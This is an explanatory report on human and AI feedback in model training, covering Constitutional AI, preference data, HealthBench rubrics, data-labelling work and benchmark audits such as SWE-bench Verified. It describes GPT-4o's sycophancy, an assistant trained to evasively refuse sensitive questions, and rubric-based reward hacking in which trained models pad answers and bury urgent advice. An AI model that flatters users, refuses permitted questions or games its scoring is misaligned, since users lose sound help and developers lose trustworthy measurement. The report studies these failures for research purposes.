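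OpenAI finished rolling out the update on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first public statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It then committed to blocking a release over bad behaviour even when the metrics look good, and to giving more weight to what testers notice when they talk to a model. Flattery is fairly easy to notice, but RLHF can also make wrong answers more convincing.

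### Constitutional AI

Anthropic had already had trouble with paid raters. When it asked crowd workers to pick the less harmful of two answers, they rewarded evasive ones like "I can't answer that" because these were harmless. The assistant learned to dodge sensitive questions, sometimes for the rest of a conversation. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) instead had a model rank answers for harmlessness, guided by 16 written principles.

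Their method starts with a model trained only to be helpful. If asked how to get into a neighbour's wifi, it might recommend an app. The researchers then have the model criticise its own answer using one of the principles, chosen at random, and rewrite the answer to remove the harm. They repeat this four times, and fine-tune a fresh pre-trained model on the rewritten answers. The criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, but the rewritten answers were generally less harmful.

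Next comes the ranking. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to a provocative request, and a second model chooses between them under a principle. One principle asks for the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The researchers record how confident the second model is as well as its choice. If it gives answer A a probability of 0.8, the loss for the reward model becomes

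−0.8 × ln P(A preferred) − 0.2 × ln P(B preferred)

which is lowest when the reward model also predicts 0.8. The rest of the training works as in RLHF. When the judging model reasoned step by step before choosing, it became far too sure of itself, and the researchers got better results by forcing its probabilities to stay between 40% and 60%.

AI made 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness and people made 135,296 for helpfulness, so people still made over 40% of the total. They also wrote the principles, 42,496 of the provocative requests, and the examples that showed the judging model how to choose. Crowd workers then made about 18,000 more comparisons to evaluate the finished models.

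Those workers judged the models trained with AI feedback to be less harmful than a model trained on human labels for harmlessness. The comparison was not entirely fair, because Anthropic had changed its instructions since collecting those labels. Workers had originally been asked only for the less harmful answer, but in the final evaluation they were told to prefer an answer that explained its objection over an equally harmless one that dodged the question. Bai and colleagues acknowledge the change and think the old labels probably rewarded evasion. Some of the advantage may therefore come from better instructions rather than from replacing people with a model.

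A model can also learn to overdo the behaviour an AI judge rewards. After too much training, the assistant added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to its replies, including its reply to a question about white supremacy.

Anyone can read a list of 16 written principles, unlike tens of thousands of rankings, which nobody can read through and summarise. Developers can also revise a principle and produce new labels without hiring anyone. Bai and colleagues admit that their choice of principles was ad hoc and that a wider group should rewrite them. They also warn that cheaper feedback makes it easier to release systems that people have hardly observed. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which now sets out how Claude should behave, is much more detailed. It lists "several Claude models" among its authors, so AI has helped write the standard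 as well as apply it.

### How much human preference data developers use now

Published training recipes from 2025 and 2026 still use human preferences, but often in modest amounts. The reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a recipe from the chip company NVIDIA, learned from 82,000 pairs of answers. About 50,000 came from two public collections of human judgements, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. InstructGPT's 33,000 rankings produced more pairs, at least six each. NVIDIA's developers generated further pairs with AI, using a strong model to write the bad answer and a weaker one to write the good answer, so that the reward model couldn't simply learn to prefer the stronger model's writing.

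Developers can reuse the same human judgements to train one model after another. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) combined HelpSteer3 with synthetic safety data and part of a public set of about 140,000 comparisons from Arena, a website where visitors vote between chatbots' answers. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) used the same mixture. In both, the reward model writes out the strengths and weaknesses of two answers before it scores them, and training penalises it when its scores differ from the human ones. *Nemotron 3 Nano* generates 16 answers to each request. Comparing every pair would take 120 comparisons, so the developers arrange the answers in a circle and compare only neighbours.

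Some developers have reduced the human role further. *Rufus-Air* (2026) collected no new human labels. It took its requests from a public preference dataset, ignored the human choices in it during training, and used an existing open reward model for scoring. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the model being trained also acts as the judge, replacing the kind of reward model that InstructGPT used. It uses rubrics and "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations".

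Preferences now also cover a smaller share of training. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning on tasks with automatic checks or rubrics is a standard stage. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) uses such checks for logic and code. For requests without a checkable answer, it keeps a reward model trained on preference pairs. It also gives no reward to answers with invented citations or overconfident claims, even if a rater might have liked them.

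Developers still pay for new human input to make models pleasant to talk to. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) used newly collected preference data to improve chat, and *GLM-5* (2026) added answers written by human experts to make the model's style more natural. All these figures come from developers who publish their methods. The training data summaries that OpenAI and Anthropic posted under California's law don't include the number of human rankings that go into ChatGPT or Claude.

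## The professionals who write marking schemes for AI, from HealthBench to Mercor

Almost anyone can judge which of two emails reads better, but judging medical advice takes medical training. Hiring doctors to rank answers only partly solves this. According to *Feeding the machine*, a feature The Verge published in late 2025, models trained on experts' preferences often just learned to sound more expert, and they invented case law even though they could pass bar exams.

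Models improved faster at programming, where automatic tests can supply the reward, but no program can test a diagnosis or a financial analysis in the same way. AI companies therefore began paying professionals to write rubrics that a model could use to mark work in their fields. Demand is still highest for software engineering, followed by finance and consulting, and one data company had a request for woodworking. Law is also popular, although legal work has proved harder to check.

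### How HealthBench works

Companies keep most of their rubrics secret, but in May 2025 OpenAI published a large set with HealthBench, a test of how well models answer questions about health. OpenAI built it with 262 doctors from 60 countries, who covered 26 specialties and 49 languages (The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*). It has 5,000 realistic conversations, each ending with a question for the model to answer.

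Physicians wrote a checklist for each conversation. When a user asks about an unresponsive neighbour, for example, the model earns points for advice to check for a pulse, find a defibrillator and perform CPR, and the checklist has 16 other items. HealthBench has 48,562 items in total, or nearly ten per conversation. TechRound reported that an item is worth up to 10 points, or carries a penalty if it describes something harmful. HealthBench also has 34 consensus items, which apply to many conversations and had the approval of at least two physicians. One of them is whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

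OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reads the conversation, the answer and an item from the marking scheme, then marks whether the answer meets that item. To see how the points add up, suppose a user writes that their father has been confused since breakfast and is slurring his words, which suggests a stroke.

| Item | Points | Does the answer do this? |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call an ambulance now | +7 | Yes |
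| Asks the user to note when the symptoms began | +5 | No |
| Warns against giving food or drink | +3 | Yes |
| Recommends aspirin | −6 | Yes |

score = (7 + 3 − 6) ÷ (7 + 5 + 3) = 4 ÷ 15 ≈ 0.27

The denominator is 15, the total for the positive items, because that is the most an answer can earn. Aspirin is dangerous if the stroke is a bleed, and this answer loses more than half its marks for recommending it. Without that recommendation, it would score 10 ÷ 15, or about 0.67.

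The physicians decided what belongs on a list like this and how much each item is worth. GPT-4.1 only has to check whether the answer mentions an ambulance, which is far easier than deciding that it should.

### How well the marking matches physicians

To test the marking, OpenAI had physicians mark answers against the consensus items as well. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed the resulting 60,896 judgements. They cite OpenAI's finding that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with each other, between 55% and 75% of the time in both cases.

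GPT-4.1's macro F1 score was 0.709. An F1 score combines the share of the marker's "met" verdicts that are right with the share of the items really met that it finds. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". Physicians marked 77% of items as met, so a marker that marked every item as met would be right 77% of the time, but its macro F1 would be only about 0.44.

Physicians gave conflicting verdicts on 22.5% of the cases. Borgohain and Mariathas looked for the cause but could not explain most of the disagreement. Differences between strict and lenient physicians explained 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and differences between items explained 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case. Physicians mostly agreed about clearly good answers and disagreed about borderline ones.

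The odds that physicians disagreed were about two and a half times as high when a conversation left out information they needed, but real medical uncertainty made no difference. Missing information explains only about 3% of the disagreement, so OpenAI could reduce the disagreement a little by writing fuller conversations.

It is reasonable to expect a marker to agree with physicians as often as they agree with each other, but that is a low standard when physicians disagree on so many cases. The choice of marker also matters. In *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), researchers put errors into answers to HealthBench questions and had three strong models from different companies mark both versions. The three gave the same verdict on only 37.7% of the pairs. Each model's most common verdict was a tie, so under the rubric the answer with errors often scored the same as the original. A physician who writes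 a checklist can't foresee every mistake, and an error that no item mentions doesn't lower the score.

*ClinConsensus* (2026), a similar Chinese test, compared two groups of physicians on 82,500 verdicts. The groups agreed well overall, but less well on plausible-sounding answers that left out something important, such as when to go to hospital.

### Scores in 2026

By OpenAI's figures, GPT-4o scored 32.0% on the original HealthBench and the company's later model o3 scored 59.8%. In 2026 OpenAI added HealthBench Professional, which covers questions that clinicians ask in their work. It has 525 cases, each with its own rubric written by physicians (*InclusionMed*, 2026). In about a third of them, physicians had deliberately looked for the models' weaknesses. The first four scores below come from the launch, as reported in Becker's Physician Leadership's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms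 physicians on clinical tasks*. The last three come from OpenAI's September announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*.

| Who wrote the answers | Score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with unlimited time and internet access | 43.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.4 |

Physicians may do badly on a test that physicians wrote because a checklist rewards covering everything, while a busy doctor may leave out what seems obvious. But the checklists don't fully explain the models' advantage. In June 2026, OpenAI reported in *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* that a panel of physicians had rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers higher than those of other physicians, and found that it missed fewer warning signs. OpenAI ran this comparison and also built HealthBench Professional, where GPT-5.4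 marks the answers of OpenAI's models and their rivals. The small gaps between the leading models therefore mean less than the large gap between them and the physicians.

### From a test to a training reward

Researchers can use a rubric to train a model as well as to mark a finished one. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a model wrote eight answers to each request, and an AI judge marked each answer against the rubric. Training then made the answers that scored above their group's average more likely. Over 300 rounds of 64 requests each, the judge marked about 150,000 answers, too many for physicians to mark.

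The scoring formula is the one in the stroke example, except that a total below zero counts as zero. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that a verifiable reward, such as whether code passes its tests, is equivalent to a rubric with a single item. Developers can also combine a verifiable reward with a rubric. In mathematics, for instance, a rubric can take marks off a correct answer reached by faulty steps. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, lists this among several uses.

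People who write rubrics told The Verge that they often spend ten hours or more refining one. People in the data industry said that AI companies order tens to hundreds of thousands of rubrics for a single training run. At ten hours each, 10,000 rubrics would take fifty people a year of full-time work.

### Training environments

Marking a written answer is enough when the job is to give advice, but a model that has to update a customer's record needs to practise doing it. A **training environment** is a simulated workplace or task with a way of scoring the results. It might be a copy of a delivery app or of a sales team's software. The model clicks and types, and learns by trial and error which actions earn points.

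As with coding agents, the scoring often has to cover the steps as well as the final result. PhysicianBench, a test of work with patients' records, checks both. *InclusionMed* describes it as having 100 cases with 670 checkpoints in total. Programs check whether the model changed the record correctly, and rubrics cover its reasoning and notes.

People also have to create the documents and tasks for these workplaces. Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 data workers for *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers* (2026), a feature in The Verge and New York Magazine. Some had done what the data company Mercor calls "world-building". A team of lawyers, consultants or bankers gets its own email accounts, calendars and chat app, and acts out a project at an invented company. In one project, a mining firm was deciding whether to go into data centres. The team produces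 a hundred or more documents, and one worker recalled spending 16-hour days writing them. A second team then uses the documents to devise tasks that the model fails, and writes rubrics and ideal answers for them. Dzieza reports that one team was called "Management Consulting World No. 133", so there may be many of these worlds.

### Scoring well and answering badly

In the earlier stroke question, one answer leaves out the ambulance but includes a question about when the symptoms began and a warning against food and drink. It scores 8 points out of 15. Another consists only of "Call an ambulance now" and scores 7. The answer that might let the father die scores higher, even though each item in the rubric is sensible. This happens because the points are added up, so several easy items can make up for missing a vital one.

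The same thing happened in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. Training a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on medical rubrics raised its HealthBench score from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score on the physicians' consensus items, which the researchers had kept out of the training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model wrote answers four times as long and buried the important advice. In one emergency, it didn't mention calling 911 until more than 2,000 characters into its answer. When told "My baby has a fever", it wrote over 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' items.

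The researchers could predict the problem before any training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions and measured how the reward changed. Mentioning one more relevant thing, without discussing it, added 7.3 points on average, while deleting the most important advice took off only 0.9. Recommending a risky test that the patient didn't need didn't lower the reward.

To fix this, the researchers put related items into groups and gave points only for a complete group. In the stroke example, calling the ambulance and not recommending aspirin could form one group, worth 7 + 6 = 13 points. The other two items form a second group, worth 8. The answer that only says to call the ambulance now gets 13 out of 21, and the one that leaves this out gets 8. The researchers also gave each group a condition that cancels its points, such as delaying urgent care. A model trained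 this way scored 36.8 on the consensus items, better than 26.0 but still well below the untrained model's 54.1. Part of the remaining gap exists because the trained model covered more, whereas the untrained model wrote cautious answers that missed most of what the rubrics required.

An AI judge scored the consensus items in this experiment, and no clinician checked the answers. But *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), by another group, found much the same. AI judges given a medical rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of requests, while the same kind of judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. Better judges would not have fixed this, because the judges with the rubric applied it correctly and it left too much out.

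Rubrics do not always fail like this. For writing and everyday conversation, the judges in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* preferred the trained models even without seeing a rubric. Researchers have tried hiding a random part of the rubric at each step, so that the model never trains on the same list twice (*Rubric Dropout*, 2026), and repairing weak rubrics before training starts (*RubricArmor*, 2026). HealthBench Professional now adjusts its scores for the length of the answer.

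### The market for expertise

Mercor began in 2023 as a recruitment firm that used AI to interview software engineers. In early 2024 Scale AI, then the best-known seller of training data, asked it for 1,200 engineers. Mercor's founders expected more such demand and started selling directly to AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have been customers. By September 2025 Mercor's revenue was running at $500 million a year, and investors later valued the company at $10 billion.

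Mercor's main rivals are Scale AI and Surge AI. Surge reportedly had revenue of more than $1 billion in 2024, compared with $870 million for Scale. Meta bought 49% of Scale in June 2025, and other AI companies moved work away from Scale because they no longer saw it as neutral. Handshake, a job site for students and graduates, said demand for its experts tripled overnight.

Nobody publishes reliable figures for what AI companies spend on this work. The Verge put the total at more than $10 billion in 2025, most of it from about five companies, but that is a rough estimate from investors and industry insiders, some of whom benefit if the market looks large.

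Mercor says that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. Scale claims to have more than 700,000 people with degrees, though they may not all have work. Recruiters have looked for chefs, private detectives, police chiefs and, in one advertisement, an expert in the humour of North American teenagers.

Pay varies widely. Surge's platform paid around $30 an hour, and an advertisement that led one copywriter to Mercor offered $45 or more. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) mentions rates of $150 an hour and above. The highest rate, $1,000 an hour, comes from Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026). Even the lower rates are far above what most labellers in Kenya or Colombia earn. But workers can't reliably predict their annual income from an hourly rate if the work can stop on any day.

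### Surveillance, cancelled projects and unpaid hours

The copywriter, whom Dzieza calls Katya, had lost work to ChatGPT. Mercor hired her after an interview with an AI called Melvin, and she joined several hundred people writing questions, ideal answers and rubrics. She liked the job. Two days after she started, the project was paused, and a few days later a supervisor said it had been cancelled. She had been counting on the money to rent a flat. Mercor later gave her almost the same job for $8 an hour less, and this time she also had to find questions the model got wrong.

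Nearly everyone Dzieza spoke to described rising demands, tighter time limits and falling pay. Another contributor wrote, in an account carried by Longreads, of being hired and fired on seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026. The chat channel and the documents would simply disappear. Mercor replied that it tries to give workers "as much notice as possible when these projects change".

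Work can also arrive at any hour. When one Mercor project announced tasks at seven in the evening, a worker asked how long they would last. Another wrote, "I'd like to know whether I can sleep or not."

Contributors have to install Insightful, a program that monitors what they do on their computers and times it to the second. The company may deduct time that the program classes as unproductive. One former television writer started switching it off while reading instructions, and worked unpaid to look faster. The data companies say they need the software to record hours accurately and to stop people using AI.

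The time limits can encourage that. A retail expert's limit for each task fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. She turned Insightful off, asked chatbots to help her write questions that chatbots couldn't answer, and had another chatbot make the result sound human. Her client was paying for human expertise but got work done partly by chatbots. Staff at data companies told Dzieza that they fight constantly to keep such material out, but nobody outside the companies knows how much gets through.

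Dzieza's interviewees are not a random sample, and most used false names because they feared retaliation. Their contracts forbid them to describe the work in any detail, and they usually don't know which company it is for. Many do know that it might help AI take their jobs. Katie Williams, a video editor who captions and rates clips for Mercor, told the Wall Street Journal that she joked with friends about "training AI to take my job someday".

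### Is human data becoming unnecessary?

The best-known evidence that a model might learn to reason without human-written demonstrations is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek described in January 2025. It was trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming. The model tried many solutions, got a reward for correct answers, and started to check its own work and try other approaches.

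However, R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between languages. DeepSeek first trained DeepSeek-R1, the model it released for general use, on a few thousand selected examples of readable reasoning, some of which people had tidied up. R1-Zero still depended on people, since it began as a model trained on human writing and its problems needed known answers. The experiment showed that a model can do without human demonstrations where an automatic check exists, but it did not test this in medicine or law.

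Some evidence from 2026 suggests that models can also replace more of the experts' work on medical AI. For the medical test in *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), a model drafts three to six rubric items for each question from the patient's record and a reference answer. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, Qwen3-4B's HealthBench score rose from 26.1 to 35.1 after it simply imitated answers written by other models, and it also did better on the physicians' consensus items. Its score on a medical exam, however, fell from 65.2 to 59.5. If physicians now prefer a model's answers to those of their colleagues, there is less reason to pay physicians to write examples for it.

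Data companies, which sell human-made data, often reply that models trained on the output of other models get worse, a problem researchers call model collapse. This is a good reason not to train successive generations of models on unfiltered output. It is a weaker objection to how developers now use synthetic data, because they discard most of what the models write and mix the rest with human data.

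Developers, however, keep buying experts' work. OpenAI said in June 2026 that physicians had reviewed more than 700,000 example answers, and that it was turning their feedback into rubrics. Mercor plans to open an office in Asia in 2027 and is looking for customers among Chinese AI developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. Many occupations also still lack public tests. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* found that 29 public tests covered only 208 of 923 American occupations, although Mercor has an obvious commercial interest in showing that gap.

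Daniel Kang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, told The Verge that if the AI companies were right about general intelligence, "as performance goes up, the need for human data goes down". Kang saw the opposite happening in 2025. Spending is imperfect evidence of this need, because companies may buy data they turn out not to need. The medical experiments are more persuasive, because the researchers needed physicians' items they had held back to measure the harm from training on rubrics.

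So the claim holds best for demonstrations and for subjects where a program can check the answer. It is weakest where someone still has to decide what a good answer is. Even there, a particular expert may not have a lasting job, since a model needs to learn a given skill only once. In a passage that Longreads quoted, Dzieza expects each gig to last only until machines can imitate it, and points out that people take years to acquire the expertise they are selling.

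## The experts who build and check AI tests such as SWE-bench Verified

A **benchmark** is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, which developers use to compare AI systems. One example is HealthBench, which scores answers against physicians' checklists. Many coding benchmarks use automatic tests instead, but many of the tests in SWE-bench, one of the best known, turned out to be unfair.

### How SWE-bench works

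SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from 12 open-source projects written in Python. Users of these projects report problems in posts called issues, and developers can propose code changes, called pull requests, to fix them. The project's maintainers, who look after the code, decide whether to merge each change. Each task gives a model the text of an issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and the model has to edit the code to resolve the issue.

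Two sets of the project's own tests then score the edit. The first set fails on the old code and passes with the developer's fix. The second passes both before and after the fix, so a failure there means the edit broke something else. The model has to pass both sets without seeing them.

The developers wrote these tests to check their own fix, so a different fix can fail them. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user pointed out that the library ignored a setting called "copy". After some discussion, the developers decided to warn people that the setting did nothing and would be removed. The test checks for the exact wording of that warning, so a model would fail if it made the setting work or worded the warning differently.

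### What the 93 developers checked

OpenAI wanted to use SWE-bench to track how well its models could work on their own, but suspected that tasks like this one made the models look less capable than they were. In 2024 it had 93 developers with Python experience examine 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. OpenAI's engineers first carefully labelled 50 tasks, and candidates had to pass a test based on these. The developers did not need to know the 12 projects beforehand, but they were given time to study the code.

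The developers checked each task for two main problems: an issue that didn't explain clearly enough what a solution must do, and tests that would reject valid solutions. They rated the severity of each problem from 0 (none) to 3, and a 2 or 3 meant the task was unfit to use. They also estimated how long an experienced engineer would need for the fix, and could report other faults, such as tests that were easy to cheat.

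Three developers judged each task separately, and OpenAI kept the most severe of their three labels, so a single objection was enough to remove a task. The ImageNet team had used majority votes. To compare the two rules, suppose that each developer notices 70% of the faulty tasks, wrongly objects to 20% of the sound ones, and makes these mistakes independently of the others.

| | Majority of three | One objection is enough |
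|---|---|---|
| Faulty tasks removed | 78% | 97% |
| Sound tasks removed | 10% | 49% |

OpenAI had tasks to spare, so losing sound ones did little harm.

The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for unclear issues and 61.1% for unfair tests. OpenAI removed 68.3% in all, so at least 31% of the tasks were flagged for both. From the roughly 540 that remained, it chose 500 for SWE-bench Verified, taking as many as it could of those expected to need more than an hour and picking the rest at random. The developers expected 196 of the 500 to take less than 15 minutes and only 45 to take more than an hour.

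GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original SWE-bench to 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified. The new set contains fewer long tasks, which explains some of the rise. But scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as expected if many of the discarded tasks were impossible.

### The 2026 audit

Developers came to report SWE-bench Verified scores routinely when they announced new models. By February 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations or to flaws in the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six experienced engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. Another team rechecked every fault the engineers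 found.

They found serious faults in 82 of these tasks (59.4%). In 49 of them, the tests required a detail that a correct solution doesn't need. For example, the tests for one task load a function called "get_annotation", which the issue doesn't mention, so they crash if a model fixes the problem without creating a function of that name. In another 26, the tests checked for things that the description left out. One of these tasks came from a pull request that fixed three issues, and its description covered only one of them, but its tests covered all three. The other seven had assorted faults.

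The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 did not solve reliably. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of all 500. That is a minimum, because the audit left out the 362 tasks that o3 solved reliably, and some of those may have tests that accept wrong solutions.

Three developers had approved each of the 82 faulty problems in 2024, and any one of them could have removed it. Those developers had to imagine a valid solution that the tests might reject. By 2026, OpenAI could examine a strong model's failed attempts, some of which were correct fixes, and this probably made the faults much easier to see. The people who rechecked ImageNet had a similar advantage because they saw a rival label next to the original.

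Faults like these matter more as models improve. Suppose a model fails all 82 faulty tasks. If it scores 33.2%, as GPT-4o did, it fails 334 tasks, and about a quarter of those are faulty. If it scores 80.9%, it fails about 96 tasks, and all but about 14 of those are faulty. The most such a model could score is 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. Two leading models may also differ by only a point or two, which is five or ten tasks, so their ranking can depend on their results on the faulty ones.

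### Models that had seen the answers

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, needed a new option called "edit_only", which wasn't explicitly requested in the issue. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added such an option around version 4.1, which the model had evidently learned from material about later versions.

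Researchers call it **contamination** when a model's training data includes a test's questions or answers. It is hard to avoid when a benchmark comes from public code that developers also use for training. To look for more of it, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns, changing its approach as it went. Another model judged how much each of the three revealed, and a further check made sure GPT-5 had not given the answer away. People then reviewed the worst cases.

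All three models had memorised some tasks. GPT-5.2 described the exact fix for one after seeing a fragment of the issue. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from the original code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash recited details of both the description and the fix when given only a task's ID number. The transcripts are strong evidence that the models had seen these tasks, but they can't be used to work out how many points this added to each model's score.

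Contamination distorts scores most where the tests are unfair. A model that has memorized the original fix can name its function "get_annotation", while a model that works only from the issue has no way to guess the name. Near the top of the scale, a higher score may therefore reflect more memorization. OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where the same questioning found fewer and milder cases of contamination.

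### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam consists of 2,500 very hard academic questions with short answers that a machine can mark. One asks how many pairs of tendons a particular bone in a hummingbird supports. In *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium report that nearly 1,000 contributors from 50 countries wrote the questions. The best 50 questions earned $5,000 each and the next 500 earned $500 each, and everyone with an accepted question could be a co-author of the paper.

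Contributors first had to try their question on several leading models, and could submit it only if the models failed. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 such questions. Reviewers with graduate degrees then helped improve them, and each question received one to three reviews. In a second round, the organisers and expert reviewers chose the final questions from about 6,000 candidates and kept some back as a private set.

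Keeping only the questions that models fail raises the share of questions with wrong official answers, because a model that answers one of these correctly is marked wrong. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 questions have a wrong official answer, and that models can solve 80% of the other 950. The filter removes 760 sound questions and leaves 190. It removes hardly any of the 50 bad ones, so their share rises from 5% to about 21%. Reviewers have to catch the wrong answers, but The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that experts spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy in full.

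FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, audited the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It used one of these agents together with independent experts, according to *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025). They found that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about half. The remaining 20% or so depended on interpretation.

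Scale AI then ran its own check and found that experts disagreed with 18% of the answers in a similar group of questions, or 25% when counted in a way closer to FutureHouse's, as quoted in *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The two teams still disagree about the rate, and published research can be wrong too. But even at 18%, a model that knew all the chemistry and biology would be marked wrong on nearly a fifth of these questions.

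### GDPval and disagreement among professionals

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) had professionals compare pieces of work instead of checking them against an official answer, which could be wrong. OpenAI recruited people from 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, to write 1,320 tasks based on their own jobs. The tasks ask for things a client or manager might want, such as a slide deck or a spreadsheet, and would take an expert seven hours on average. At least three people reviewed every task.

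For 220 of the tasks, other experts from the same occupation compared the work of models with the work of a human professional, without being told which was which. They preferred Claude Opus 4.1's work, or rated it equally good, 47.6% of the time, the best result of the seven models in the study. A comparison took more than an hour on average. Each model did every task three times and three people judged each attempt, which makes

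220 tasks × 3 attempts × 3 graders = 1,980 comparisons per model

or about a year of full-time work for one person.

The graders agreed with each other 71% of the time, slightly less often than the contractors who ranked answers for InstructGPT, although the tasks were very different. Professionals evidently disagree about whether a clear report with a small mistake is better than a dull one without it. OpenAI also trained an automatic grader, which agreed with the human graders 66% of the time. That is close to the human rate, but the two aren't interchangeable, because careless mistakes tend to cancel out over 1,980 comparisons, while a consistent bias towards attractive formatting would not. OpenAI still recommends human graders.

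The comparisons were not perfectly blind either. OpenAI removed the models' names from the files but did not edit the writing. Its own models used a lot of em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. A grader who recognised these habits could have let an opinion of AI, or of one company, affect the verdict.

### Would a maintainer merge it?

Even fair tests leave out much of what programmers care about. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing who or what had written them. They would have rejected about half of the changes that had passed the tests, because the code was badly written, ignored the project's conventions, broke other code or didn't solve the problem.

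METR also gave the maintainers 47 changes by human developers that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. With so few changes, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, but maintainers clearly don't all apply the same standard. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate counts as reaching half the human level. The "about half" figure already includes this correction. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models had no chance to respond to criticism, which human developers usually have.

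The AI company Cognition has built a benchmark that tests whether maintainers would accept a change to their project. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how more than 20 maintainers wrote 150 tasks for the first version, based on projects they maintain. They spent over 40 hours on each task, or at least 6,000 hours in total. Each task has a rubric in which some items are **blockers**, faults for which the maintainer would refuse the change. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of the rubric items it meets.

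One task asks for a new function that handles every warning a program prints. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and sent the other lines straight to the error output. The printed text is the same, so an ordinary test of the output would pass, but the maintainer made this a blocker. If the function were later changed to save warnings in a file, the first line would go to the file and the rest would still appear on the screen.

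Tests run the code as it is now, but maintainers also have to think about the people who will change it later. They ask whether new code reuses what the project already has, whether it leaves unrelated files alone, and whether colleagues can read it. Programs can check some of this, such as which files a change touches. An AI judge applies the maintainer's written criteria for readability and style.

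Cognition also tried to prevent the faults that spoiled SWE-bench Verified. Each task's writer tries to pass it with a bad solution, as a lazy or dishonest programmer might, then writes a good but unusual solution to make sure the rubric accepts it. If a solution uses a different function name from the tests, an AI model adapts the tests to fit.

In October 2026 Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder version with 43% more blockers. It puts more weight on thoroughness, which means meeting requirements that a good programmer would work out without being told. For example, if the request mentions a bug in one place and similar code has the same bug, the model should fix both. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest at launch with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%.

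The reviewers also found problems in the human code. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project originally merged, often because a review had found an overlooked case. In one project, an AI agent helping with the checks discovered a security hole in the merged code. Cognition reported it to the maintainers after people had confirmed it.

Cognition has a commercial interest in the results, since it sells a coding agent and trains its own models. Its *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) advertised the SWE-2 model with a score of 50.0% on FrontierCode 1.1, the previous version. But on the new version, SWE-2 scored 23.9% and fell from third to sixth among the eight models that Cognition compared on both.

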